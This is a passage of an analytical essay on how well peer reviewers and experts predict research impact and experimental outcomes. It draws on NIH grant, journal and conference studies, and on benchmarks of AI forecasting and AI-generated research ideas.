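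The correction is also irrelevant to some decisions. A funder choosing between proposals near its funding cutoff needs to know how well scores predict outcomes in that range, so the weak correlation there is the right one to use. Using that correlation to argue that reviewers cannot screen out bad proposals is misleading, because the data exclude nearly all the proposals that reviewers rejected.

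### Grants below the usual line

In 2009 a US economic stimulus law gave the NIH an extra $10.4 billion. The agency used part of it to fund applications that reviewers had rated well but that missed the cutoff for funding. Researchers could then observe projects that would normally have received no money.

*Citation impact of NHLBI R01 grants* (Danthi, Wu and colleagues, 2015) compared 165 of these grants with 458 that had met the heart institute's usual funding cutoff that year.

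| | Usual line | Stimulus money |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | 458 | 165 |
| Median total funding | $1.87 million | $1.03 million |
| Median duration | 4.9 years | 3.0 years |
| Papers by May 2014 | 3,895 | 996 |
| Papers per grant | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Median citation impact per $1 million | 2.03 | 2.15 |

The last row adjusts citations for subject, article type and year. The difference in that row could easily be due to chance (P = 0.61), so the study gives no sign that the money below the line produced fewer adjusted citations. But it does not show that the two groups were equal. A rough calculation from the spread of the results gives the difference a standard error of about 0.3, or 15% of the median, so the study could easily have missed a difference of that size.

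*Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014) found such a gap between stimulus projects and regular ones across the whole agency. The stimulus projects' publications had 13.8% less impact per dollar. Regular projects were also 2.2 percentage points more likely to produce articles in the most-cited 5%, though stimulus projects were no more likely to produce no publications. The study covered several thousand stimulus projects, enough to detect a difference that could not be detected with the heart institute's 165 grants.

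The NIH's selection process therefore seems to have picked somewhat better projects on average. But the gap almost disappeared when Park and colleagues adjusted for visible features such as the team's size, its recent grant money and its institution's record of winning grants. A funder might have chosen nearly as well using those features alone. Li and Agha still found an association between scores and outcomes after similar adjustments, so the two studies suggest different answers about how much reviewers' judgments add to the information in an applicant's record. This may be because Li and Agha used the scores themselves, while Park and colleagues compared two broad groups.

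Dividing by dollars is also debatable. If a grant's second million dollars adds less than its first, small grants will look more efficient even when their ideas are no better. Gallo and colleagues found no relation between a project's budget and its citations. If that held at the NIH, a per-dollar comparison would favour the smaller stimulus grants.

### Papers and their authors

Conference reviewers read finished papers, so they know the results that a grant panel has to guess. This should make later influence easier to predict. In 2021, Cortes and Lawrence counted citations to papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014. They used the logarithm of citation counts to reduce the effect of a few extremely popular papers. For the 414 accepted papers they could trace, the correlation with reviewers' quality scores was 0.051, with a standard error of 0.049, so it could well be zero.

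Cortes and Lawrence also traced where 680 rejected papers eventually appeared. Among these, better scores did go with more citations. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) gives the correlation as 0.22 and suggests that it is lower for accepted papers because their scores span a narrower range. Cortes and Lawrence concluded instead that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

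Given a correlation of 0.22 among the lowest-scoring 77% of submissions, the formula above predicts about 0.29 across all submissions and 0.14 among the top 23%. The observed correlation in the top group was 0.051, almost two standard errors below 0.14. Range restriction could therefore explain much of the difference between the two groups, and the evidence that reviewers are also worse at judging good papers is suggestive at best. The rejected papers also ended up in different outlets. If those with higher scores reached more prominent journals and conferences, the outlets themselves may have brought them more readers and citations.

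Similar caution applies to *Past performance, peer review, and project selection* (van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff, 2009), which seems to show reviewers choosing poorly among strong candidates. It studied 1,178 applications to the Dutch research council for the social sciences. The council distinguished applicants with above-average publication records from those with below-average ones, but did not distinguish among the stronger applicants. The best-performing rejected applicants had better records than the funded ones, but this would be likely even if the council chose well overall, because those rejected applicants were selected for their records. The study also measured past performance, so it does not test whether the council could predict what applicants would do next.

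Authors may be better than reviewers at judging which of their own papers will matter. In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked authors with several submissions to ICML 2023, another machine learning conference, to rank their own papers before the review results were final. They collected rankings from 1,342 authors, covering 2,592 papers, and used a method called the Isotonic Mechanism to adjust the reviewers' scores based on each author's ranking. The adjusted scores were closer than the raw ones to the score a paper would be expected to get from reviewers in general. This shows that authors' rankings can reduce noise in review scores, but not that they identify valuable research.

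*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) used the same rankings to predict citations over 16 months. The papers that authors ranked highest received twice as many citations on average as those they ranked lowest, among both accepted and rejected submissions. The rankings also predicted citations better than the review scores did. Since each author ranked only their own work, differences in fame between authors cannot explain much of this.

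Authors know details of their work that reviewers cannot learn in a few hours of reading. They can also make their predictions come true by presenting a favourite paper at more events or building on it in their next project. Sixteen months is too short to tell whether the work lasted.

The ICML result gives little reason to expect an AI system to rank its own research proposals well. The ICML authors had done the research and seen how it turned out, whereas a system that has only written a proposal has no such advantage over the people judging it.

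### What citations leave out

A panel can be right that a question is important, and the project can still earn few citations because its method fails. The scores also reflect more than importance, since NIH reviewers consider the approach, the investigator and the setting as well as the significance of the question. These studies therefore compare an overall judgement of a proposal with the attention its results received, and none of them tests judgements of importance separately.

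Citations are an imperfect measure of a project's value, even when the project succeeds. Lindner and Nakamura argue that scientists choose what to cite mainly to persuade readers, and that they cite striking positive results more often than equally relevant studies with small or null effects. Other researchers have tried and failed to reproduce the results of some papers with over a thousand citations. Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues (2024) write in *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* that citations capture only one aspect of quality, and perhaps not very well. Citation counts also miss research that changes a product or a public policy without attracting academic interest.

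Li and Agha found that projects with better scores tended to produce more patents. Patents are only a partial check, but this result makes it less likely that reviewers were only predicting academic fashion. Patents may also be slow to reflect a project's importance. In Chemistry World's *Statistical analysis finds high peer review scores are linked to more ‘impactful’ research*, a commentator named Flanagan notes that transformative work may take much longer than ordinary good work to have a measurable effect, and that these indicators may never pick it up.

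These flaws can make reviewers look worse or better than they are. If citations have a correlation of 0.5 with real value, and scores are related to citations only through that value, then scores correlate twice as strongly with value as with citations. The estimate of 0.19 for all NIH applicants would then become 0.38. But if reviewers and later authors both favour fashionable topics, scores will correlate with citations for reasons unrelated to value. We can't tell from the available data which effect is larger.

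### How funding changes the outcome

A panel's score also affects what happens to the project. Funded researchers can hire staff and buy equipment, while rejected ones may scale the work down or never do it. Bornmann, Wallon and Ledin (2008), in *Does the Committee Peer Review Select the Best Applicants for Funding?*, partly avoided the usual range restriction by following rejected applicants too. They had data on 130 successful and 538 unsuccessful applicants to a European fellowship programme in the life sciences. But this comparison alone cannot separate the committee's foresight from the benefit of the fellowship.

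Looking only at funded projects reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Lindner and Nakamura found that applications with worse scores had more of their requested budget and time cut, which would lead to fewer papers and make the scores look more predictive. Other parts of the process make the scores look less predictive. About 15% of awards went to applications that would have missed out if the NIH had followed the scores strictly. Officials picked these because they saw particular promise in them, and often had applicants fix weaknesses before the work began. When a project did well after such changes, its low score looks like a mistake, even if the original plan would have failed as the reviewers expected.

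Lindner and Nakamura, who both worked at the NIH centre that manages these reviews, concluded that nobody had yet properly tested whether the scores predict impact. A proper test would require funding projects chosen at random from the whole range of scores. Wang came closer than most by studying papers that ICLR had rejected. Among these, higher average scores were associated with more citations, but the study covered finished papers rather than proposals.

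A laboratory that checks its reviewers only against the AI-written proposals they approved will have the same problems. The scores will span a narrow range, and the approved projects may have received more computing time or staff help because people expected them to succeed. To measure the reviewers' foresight, the laboratory would also have to run some of the rejected proposals with the same resources.

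## What kinds of important work do experts undervalue?

Random errors in reviewers' judgments affect all kinds of research, and a funder can reduce them by adding reviewers. A bias that reviewers share is harder to notice, because a whole type of research can go unfunded while every panel agrees that it chose well. Many scientists believe that reviewers are biased against new and risky ideas, but experiments, grant records and citation histories only partly support that belief.

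### Close experts and novel proposals

The best controlled test took place inside a real grant competition for research on endocrine disease at an American medical school. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, had 142 of the school's researchers each score 15 proposals drawn at random from 150. The evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them. They rated each proposal from 1 to 10 for its impact on "disease care, patients, or research", which is closer to a judgement of importance than most grant scores.

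A librarian labelled the proposals with standard medical keywords. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's intellectual distance from an evaluator by how little its keywords overlapped with those of the evaluator's own papers. They measured novelty by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature.

Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The closest evaluators scored about one point lower than the most distant, a large gap given that scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 after adjusting for differences between proposals and between evaluators. Evaluators were assigned to proposals at random, so the effect is causal. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that specialists notice more of a proposal's flaws. This severity can distort the ranking when a proposal from a field with many specialists competes with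 one that only outsiders are available to review, but not if every proposal gets equally specialised reviewers.

The result for novelty is less secure. A straight-line estimate with many controls puts the most novel proposals 2.7 points below the least novel. But scores rose with novelty at first, and the penalty came mainly from the most novel fifth. That fifth probably contained fewer than 20 proposals, since the analysis used 689 scores of at most 72 proposals. Researchers also cannot assign novelty at random. Boudreau and colleagues had no measure of the proposals' true quality, so they could not rule out that highly novel proposals deserve lower scores on average.

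### Novelty and risk

Research can be new without being risky, or risky even when its topic is familiar. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) separates novelty from risk using 103,164 funding cycles of NIH R01 grants from 1980 to 2015. It examines which grants were renewed and measures risk in four ways, all based on what the grant's first cycle produced.

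| What counted as risky | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth, compared with the safest tenth |
|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes, either breakthroughs or failures | 9.5 points lower |
| Work that challenged existing knowledge instead of consolidating it | 11.1 points lower |
| A change of direction from the investigator's earlier work | 6.9 points lower |
| A topic far from what others in the field were studying | 4.0 points lower |

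These gaps amount to declines of roughly 10% to 24%. Novelty, however, was associated with higher renewal rates. The penalty for risk was larger for new investigators.

Part of the penalty may be sensible, since a panel has good reason not to renew a grant whose first cycle failed. Another part may arise because some scientists never apply for renewal. Those who have changed direction may prefer to apply for a new grant instead of a renewal. The public records that Azoulay and Greenblatt used cover only funded applications, so a grant whose holder never applied for renewal looks the same as one that a panel turned down.

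Azoulay and Greenblatt suspect that the penalty is excessive. Among renewed grants, the riskier ones produced papers that patents cited more often, which would make sense if panels held risky grants to a higher standard. But we can't infer much about the grants that narrowly missed renewal from the average of those that won it. A few big successes could raise the average for risky grants even if the risky grants near the cut-off were no better than the safe ones there.

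Journals seem to welcome novelty. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues studied peer review at 49 journals in the life and physical sciences in *Is novel research worth doing?* (2022). They measured a manuscript's novelty by how unusual the combinations of journals in its references were. More novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted, even when reviewers were similarly enthusiastic, so editors may have favoured them. Wang also cites the study's finding that reviewers disagreed about as much over novel manuscripts as over conventional ones.

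This openness to unusual approaches in finished manuscripts may not extend to grant panels, which have to judge an approach before anyone knows whether it works. Even so, the three studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Boudreau and colleagues found a penalty only for extreme novelty, and Azoulay and Greenblatt found none. Risk seems to cause more trouble than novelty. In an experiment by Gallo and Schmaling (2022), 605 experienced reviewers scored mock review statements, and their scores varied more when the statements described riskier research.

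Guthrie and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in their 2018 review of 105 studies. According to Wang, they concluded that the clearest documented effect of grant review is a bias against innovative work. However, the review came out before the studies of journals and renewals, and "innovative" can mean novel, risky or both.

### Recognition that comes late

If important work takes years to attract attention, early citations will make some good choices look like mistakes. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, followed 661,643 papers published in 2001 for 15 years. They counted a paper as novel if its references paired journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs with little in common. About 89% of the papers contained no new pair. They classed papers in the top 1% of their field on this measure as highly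 novel.

Highly novel papers had 57% higher odds of being among the 1% most cited in their field than similar papers with no new pairs. They also had 15% higher odds of being in the least-cited tenth rather than the middle 80%. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of reaching the top 1%, 57% higher odds raise that chance to about 1.6%, so novelty alone is a poor guide to which papers will be highly cited.

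Highly novel papers were less likely than conventional ones to be among the most cited in the first two years, and more likely only from the fourth year on. Their odds of being among the most cited were 95% higher in other fields, but they had no clear advantage in their own. This is a concern for funding panels, which tend to recruit reviewers from the proposal's own field.

Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers appeared in less-cited journals than comparable papers did, and took this as a sign that leading journals resist them. But *The Right Job and the Job Right* reports that novel papers tend to end up in top journals. It also finds that high novelty raises the odds of a big hit by about 50%, so there is better evidence that novel papers succeed than that journals resist them.

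A microscopy paper by Denk and Horstmann (2004) is a documented case of late recognition. They put a cutting tool inside an electron microscope. The microscope images the surface of a block of tissue, the tool shaves off a thin slice, and the microscope images the next layer. This automated the collection of images detailed enough to show connections between individual neurons, and has contributed to efforts to map the human brain. The paper cited 19 journals, which form 171 pairs. Nine of the pairs were new combinations, and all nine linked a materials science journal to journals in fields such as neuroscience and cell biology. The paper did not join the 1% most cited in biology until 2012.

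The experts who reviewed the paper recognized its value, though. It appeared in *PLOS Biology*, which was already among the most-cited quarter of biology journals. Other scientists were slow to take up the work.

Even a long list of reviewers' mistakes would not show how often reviewers are wrong, because people remember the rejected ideas that succeeded and forget the rest. Suppose reviewers reject 900 of 1,000 proposals, including five of the ten best. They have rejected half of the best work, but 5% of the proposals they accepted are among the ten best, compared with only 0.6% of those they rejected.

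To find how often recognition is delayed, researchers have to start from all papers, including forgotten ones. The Scientist's *The Myth of Delayed Recognition* describes a search through 450,000 articles from 1980 for papers that received few citations for five years and many over the next 15. Such papers were rare. This is compatible with the results of Wang and colleagues, since a novel paper can lag behind others in citations for two or three years without going unnoticed for five.

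### What leading journals turned down

Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) tracked 1,008 manuscripts, both accepted and rejected, that were submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals: *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*. According to *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014), a news report on the study, the journals accepted 62. On the whole they chose well, because manuscripts with better reviews later received more citations, and those that editors rejected without review received fewer than those they sent to reviewers. But the journals rejected the 14 most-cited papers, roughly the top 2% of the 808 that were eventually published. Editors rejected 12 of these without review.

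The blog post *Does peer review fail to spot outstanding research?* points out that the journals accepted only 6.2% of submissions. If they had picked at random, they would have missed all 14 about 40% of the time, or about 33% counting only the 808 published manuscripts. So the result is not evidence of a bias against the best papers.

It is evidence that the journals were not very good at finding them. If each top paper had a probability p of acceptance, independently of the others, the journals would miss all 14 with probability

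(1 − p)¹⁴

which falls below 5% once p exceeds 19%. About 7.7% of the published manuscripts had been accepted by these journals, so the result is compatible with top papers being up to two and a half times as likely as others to get in, but not with much greater skill than that. Even this is uncertain, because Siler and colleagues did not fix the number 14 in advance, as the blog post notes, and a cut-off chosen afterwards can make the record look worse.

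A larger study, *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* (Paine and Fox, 2018), is more favorable to journals. It used a survey of authors to trace earlier rejections of 10,580 ecology papers. Papers that later ranked in the most-cited tenth of their journal were only 23% as likely as ordinary papers to have been rejected without review, and 41% as likely to have been rejected after review. Only 3.8% of rejected papers later received more citations than the median paper in the journal that had rejected them.

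The last figure probably makes the journals look better at judging papers than they are, because most rejected papers moved to less prominent journals, where fewer people would read them. Paine and Fox also looked at the top tenth of papers, while the troubling result in medicine concerns the top 2%, so journals could be good at recognising strong work and still miss the most exceptional papers.

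### One enthusiastic reviewer

Some funders let a single reviewer overrule the panel by guaranteeing support for one proposal, a rule known as a "golden ticket". The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used one since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation proposes trials in its 2027 budget request. The case for the rule starts from the claim in *Choose Your Moments* that novel ideas are less likely to receive consistently high scores, so funders who average scores tend to pass them over. A lone supporter may have seen something the others missed, but may also have misjudged the proposal.

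Wang (2026) tested this idea on 10,625 submissions that the ICLR conference rejected between 2017 and 2024, excluding 2020. Wang supposed that the conference could have accepted 10% more papers each year, 686 extra in total, and compared several ways of choosing them. One ranked papers by the panel's mean score. Another, "minority support", ranked them by the gap between their highest and second-highest scores, after adjusting for the mean and the number of reviewers. Wang then compared the chosen papers by their citation percentile among submissions from the same year. The table shows each rule's advantage over a lottery in percentile points, with 95% intervals.

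| Rule for filling the extra places | Citations over two years | Citations over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's mean score | 6.6 (4.1 to 8.7) | 11.1 (7.9 to 14.1) |
| Highest single score | 5.6 (3.6 to 8.5) | 9.0 (6.4 to 13.3) |
| Disagreement in either direction | 1.9 (−0.3 to 4.3) | 3.6 (0.5 to 7.1) |
| Minority support | −1.1 (−3.6 to 1.0) | −1.1 (−4.8 to 1.9) |

Over two years, the papers with the best mean scores ended up 7.75 percentile points higher than those with the most minority support (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). The papers with the most minority support ended up within five points of papers chosen by lottery. With half as many extra places, the data were too imprecise to establish that the difference from a lottery was under five points.

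Ranking by the highest single score worked well, but the advantage disappeared once Wang adjusted for the mean, which a high score also raises. Wang also compared pairs of papers with the same year, mean score and number of reviewers, where only one paper had a reviewer who rated it good enough to accept. In the 698 pairs with known outcomes, that paper finished 0.17 points higher, well within the margin of error.

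Wang could not find two-year citation outcomes for 30.2% of the rejected papers, almost all of them from 2022 or later. The pattern held under three different assumptions about these papers. Without any assumptions, minority support could be anywhere from 31 points worse than a lottery to 30 points better. It would beat the lottery by five points only if the 231 selected papers with missing outcomes averaged about 18 points above the rejected papers with known outcomes from the same years. That seems unlikely, particularly because the panel's mean had an even larger lead in the three-year analysis, which has outcomes for 86% of the papers.

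A bigger limitation is that the study measures average success, while supporters of golden tickets hope to find rare breakthroughs. If 1% of papers chosen by lottery and 2% of those chosen by lone enthusiasts reached the top 1% for citations, the enthusiasts would find twice as many breakthroughs. But moving one paper in a hundred from the middle of the ranking to the top raises the average by only about half a percentile point, which is too little to detect reliably when the interval for minority support is more than four points wide. A paper that transforms its field also scores barely higher on a percentile scale than one that just makes the top 1%.

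The follow-up may also be too short. In the data on papers from 2001, highly novel work overtook conventional work only in the fourth year. Machine learning moves faster than most fields, but nobody has shown that this removes the delay.

High scores also differ from golden tickets because a reviewer with only one ticket would have to think harder about where to use it. Some lone supporters may score every paper generously, which Wang could not check because ICLR gives reviewers a new alias for each paper. The closest evidence on real decisions comes from ARPA-E, a US agency that funds energy research, where programme directors choose projects themselves. Wang cites Goldstein and Kearney (2024), who found that the directors favoured proposals on which reviewers disagreed, with no significant loss in short-term performance. It is unknown whether this produced more breakthroughs.

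### When an AI's choices depart from expert opinion

An AI system with better judgement than human experts would sometimes propose work that the experts consider misguided. If reviewers undervalue very unusual proposals, their rejection of such a proposal is weaker evidence against it.

Suppose that 5% of proposals are excellent. Among conventional proposals, reviewers reject half of the excellent ones and 90% of the rest, so a rejected proposal has a 2.8% chance of being excellent. Among very unusual proposals, they reject 80% of the excellent ones and 95% of the rest, so the chance is 4.2%. Rejection is less informative for unusual proposals, but it still lowers the chance that they are excellent. It would raise that chance only if reviewers rejected excellent work more often than other work, and none of these studies shows that they do. Anyone who wants to pursue the AI's proposal after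 a rejection needs some other reason to believe in it.

Studies of human proposals are weak evidence about AI proposals for several reasons. A scientist who submits a strange idea has usually spent months on it and has a reputation to lose. A language model can quickly generate thousands of strange ideas, so the share of excellent ones could be far below 5%. It could also score highly on the novelty measures in these studies just by combining unrelated topics. But a model trained on existing papers may mostly propose conventional work, so a bias against extreme novelty would seldom matter.

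Expert ratings of AI proposals cannot show whether experts undervalue unfamiliar work. In *IdeaTaste*, experts gave lower marks for feasibility and likely success to AI proposals that matched nothing in the later literature. The experts may have been right, or they may have marked these proposals down for being unfamiliar. More experts of the same kind would not show which explanation is correct, and a model trained on their scores would learn any such bias.

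The effect of intellectual distance is more likely to carry over to AI proposals, because the evaluators in that experiment judged the text without knowing who wrote it. If a laboratory has specialists review an AI's proposals in one area and generalists review those in another, it may favour the second area only because the generalists noticed fewer flaws.

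## Can experts tell in advance which research ideas will work?

Asking experts to predict an experiment's result from its description tests their foresight faster and more directly than citations do. The result is usually known within months and is hard to dispute. Such forecasts mainly test whether people can judge tractability, the chance that research will succeed, and experts do much better in some fields than in others.

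### Forecasting the results of experiments

For *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), the economists DellaVigna and Pope had thousands of online workers tap keys as fast as they could for different incentives, such as higher pay per tap or a donation to charity. They asked 208 academic experts to predict how hard people would work under 15 of these incentives. The experts' average forecast was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts, because much of the individual error cancelled out in the average. Experts with more citations or a higher academic rank were no more accurate. As a group, the experts came closer to the true numbers than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the incentives, which is what someone choosing between projects needs to do.

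Scientists can also predict, to some extent, which published findings will hold up when another team repeats the experiment. Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues tested this in *Using Prediction Markets to Estimate the Reproducibility of Scientific Research* (2015). In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a group estimate of its probability. The markets were right about 29 of 41 psychology studies, or 71%. That is only 10 percentage points better than always predicting failure, since 25 of the 41 failed to replicate. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) ran a similar project on 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and the markets were right about 18. *Predicting Replicability* (Gordon and colleagues, 2021) pooled four such projects and found 73% accuracy across 103 findings. Simple surveys of the same experts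 were almost as informative as the markets.

Cancer researchers did much worse. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (2017), Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman collected forecasts for the first replications in a large cancer biology project. On average, the researchers gave a replication a 75% chance of again finding a statistically significant effect. None of the five replications with reported results found one. Five studies are too few to estimate how accurate cancer researchers usually are, but these researchers were too optimistic as a group, so averaging their forecasts could not have corrected the error. Those with the most expertise in the topic were less accurate than the others.

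Forecasting is even harder when the question is open-ended. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) drew 405 questions from recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Some were multiple-choice, and others required a number or an explanation. Human experts answered about 20% correctly, and AI models between 14% and 26%. But the experts knew which outcomes they could predict. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered impossible to answer without doing the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models, which date from 2025 or earlier, were right about 20% of the time however confident they were.

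Experts do not always know when they cannot tell whether an idea will work, so they may guess when they could ask for a pilot study. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) covers A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different users to see which works better. Fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience predicted the results of 50 tests and were right 48.5% of the time. They did no better when they were confident, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 tests.

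These practitioners agreed strongly with one another (0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If they gave both answers about equally often, any two of them agreed on about three quarters of the tests. But their agreement is almost no evidence of accuracy, because they shared the same mistaken beliefs about what works. If their errors had been independent, this rate of agreement would imply an accuracy of 86%, but *The Judge Knows When It Knows* estimates that the 15 experts were equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

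### From predicting results to judging importance

Even an expert who forecasts results well may be poor at judging importance. Suppose one project has an 80% chance of success and would be worth 1 unit if it succeeded, while another has a 10% chance and would be worth 20. A perfect forecaster would say that the first is more likely to work, but the second has the higher expected value, 2 units compared with 0.8. Seeing that requires judging how much each project would be worth, as well as how likely it is to succeed.

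Forecasters also skip much of the hard work, because someone has already chosen the problem, designed the experiment and decided what counts as success. When they predict replications, they have clues such as the strength of the original statistical evidence, which Gordon and colleagues found was related to whether a finding replicated. Nobody has a comparable clue to how much a question matters. Forecasters can also learn from their mistakes within months, while someone who misjudges a problem's importance may never find out.

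Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a researcher who can predict an experiment's result can skip the experiment and save the computing budget for those with uncertain outcomes. The most useful experiments may therefore be the ones whose results forecasters predict least accurately.

Poor forecasting does make it harder to choose problems well, though. If experts cannot tell whether the second project has a 10% or a 1% chance of success, they do not know whether its expected value is 2 or 0.2, and the first project may be the better choice. An expert who judges importance very well could still choose badly if their estimates of success were off by a factor of ten.

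### Which of two AI ideas will perform better?

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of human and machine forecasts in AI research. Each question describes a research goal and two ideas for reaching it, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. The judge predicts which idea does better on a set of benchmarks. Wen and colleagues took the ideas and results from conference papers and left the results out of the descriptions. They trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool that searches for related papers. People checked the 1,585 pairs in the test set.

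For the human comparison, 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, judged 45 pairs. Five people with relevant experience considered each pair, and each person spent about nine minutes on it.

| Judge | Correct, out of 45 pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 27 | 60.0% |
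| AI system | 29 | 64.4% |

The system got seven more pairs right than the majority vote did. With a sample of 45 pairs, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. The system's 77% accuracy on the full test set is a far more precise estimate, but no experts judged that set.

The result for the experts is also imprecise, but it gives no sign that they could do better than guess. They also didn't agree much with each other. Wen and colleagues report that an expert's answer matched the majority's 75% of the time and liken this to agreement between conference reviewers. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people tossing coins would match it 69% of the time. Unlike the practitioners who predicted A/B tests, these experts seem to have shared few mistaken beliefs, though mathematically complex ideas that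 did not work often misled them.

The AI models were scored more strictly than the experts. They answered each question twice, with the two ideas in opposite orders, and got credit only if both answers were right. A model that answered at random each time would score 25%, while a person who answered once at random would score 50%. GPT-4.1 without the special training scored about 52%. Wen and colleagues conclude that it did no better than guessing, which is too harsh, although a model that consistently chose ideas with some irrelevant feature could also score 50%. Because of the stricter scoring, the comparison with the experts may also understate how good the trained system was.

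A language model could also do well by remembering published results. To guard against this, Wen and colleagues made sure that at least one idea in every test pair appeared after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ends, and limited the search tool to papers from before that date. They also tested whether the system relied on superficial clues. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea did not mislead it, and it was about as accurate when the older idea was the better one. It slightly favored longer descriptions.

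The strongest check used 33 pairs based on unpublished projects, whose results the system could not have seen. The system got 21 right, or 63.6%. The sample is too small to tell whether this is worse than the 77% on published ideas, or to rule out guessing with much confidence. The descriptions also came from papers that researchers wrote after running the experiments. People who know a method worked may describe it differently from people who only hope it will, even if they leave out the results.

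### Newer forecasting tests

Later studies suggest that small models can learn this skill too. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public rankings of NLP methods. A small model trained on these pairs reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, a much larger OpenAI model without this training. Another version of the small model scored 67.5% on the test set built by Wen and colleagues.

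Some of that skill was specific to the training data. On newer pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, the best version scored 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%. Mule and colleagues counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so these scores may still be better than guessing. One version tended to justify its choices by calling an idea "more recent", even though the descriptions contained no dates. A model that learns that newer methods usually beat older ones can predict benchmark results well without learning why any method works. Mule and colleagues did not test human experts.

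The best test of current models is by Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*. They had AI models propose 288 changes to machine learning programs, ran the changes and asked five models to predict how much each would alter the program's score. The most accurate was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which got the direction right for 82% of the changes. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the results. If predictions and results follow a normal distribution, this correlation means that choosing the idea the model ranks highest gains, on average, 70% of what one would gain by always choosing the best idea.

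That would save a lot of computing time, but the test is easier than ordinary research in one respect. To get a balanced sample, Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the changes to be designed to worsen the score. The proposals had to be plausible, and many had the opposite of the intended effect, but a researcher choosing between ideas that are all meant to help may find their effects harder to tell apart. This study also had no human comparison.

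Skill at one forecasting task does not guarantee skill at another, even within machine learning. In Kanke's study, agents' forecasts of their own experiments were better than a base rate. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), models saw the early part of a run and predicted how its best score would develop. Across all the data sources, no model did better than assuming that the score would stay where it was. That assumption was hard to improve on because the best score never rose again in more than a hundred of the test cases. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the full context of the run increased its error by 27% compared with showing it only the curve.

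In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), people correctly answered 73% of yes-or-no questions about 100 advances related to AI, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, which was given the same evidence. This is weak evidence about how people compare with AI now, because OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024. Many of the advances had already happened when the participants made their forecasts. The participants skipped any advances they recognised, but they may have picked up related news without realising it.

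### AI-written ideas on paper

All these tests compare forecasts with actual results. Judging new research ideas is more open-ended, and two linked studies followed the same ideas from proposal to finished project. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 NLP researchers to write one idea each. Each idea had to be about prompting, which means improving a model's answers by changing its instructions, and had to fit one of seven topics, such as safety or mathematics.

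An AI system wrote ideas on the same topics. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to produce 4,000 short ideas per topic, then expanded and ranked the roughly 200 that were distinct. The reviewers saw 49 human ideas, the AI system's 49 highest-ranked ideas, and 49 AI ideas that Si had chosen by hand. Some ideas were in both AI groups. A language model rewrote every proposal in the same style to hide who had written it. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the human and AI ideas apart were right half the time, no better than guessing.

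In total, 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews. The table shows their average scores from 1 to 10.

| | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by AI | AI ideas, chosen by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Si and colleagues found that the AI ideas' advantage in novelty was statistically significant whether they treated the reviews, the ideas or the reviewers as the unit of analysis. The human ideas and the AI ideas that the AI had ranked differed only slightly in overall score, and that difference was not statistically significant. The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea specifically for the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas.

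The reviewers did not agree much about which ideas were best. Si and colleagues repeatedly split each idea's reviewers into two groups and checked whether the groups agreed on which ideas belonged in the top and bottom quarters. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. NeurIPS reviewers in 2021 reached 66% on the same measure, but they were judging finished papers.

Reviewers also seem to have given little weight to whether an idea could be carried out. Their overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but barely with feasibility (0.10). Excitement is the closest of these scores to importance, because the review form explained it in terms of impact and influence on the field.

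### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

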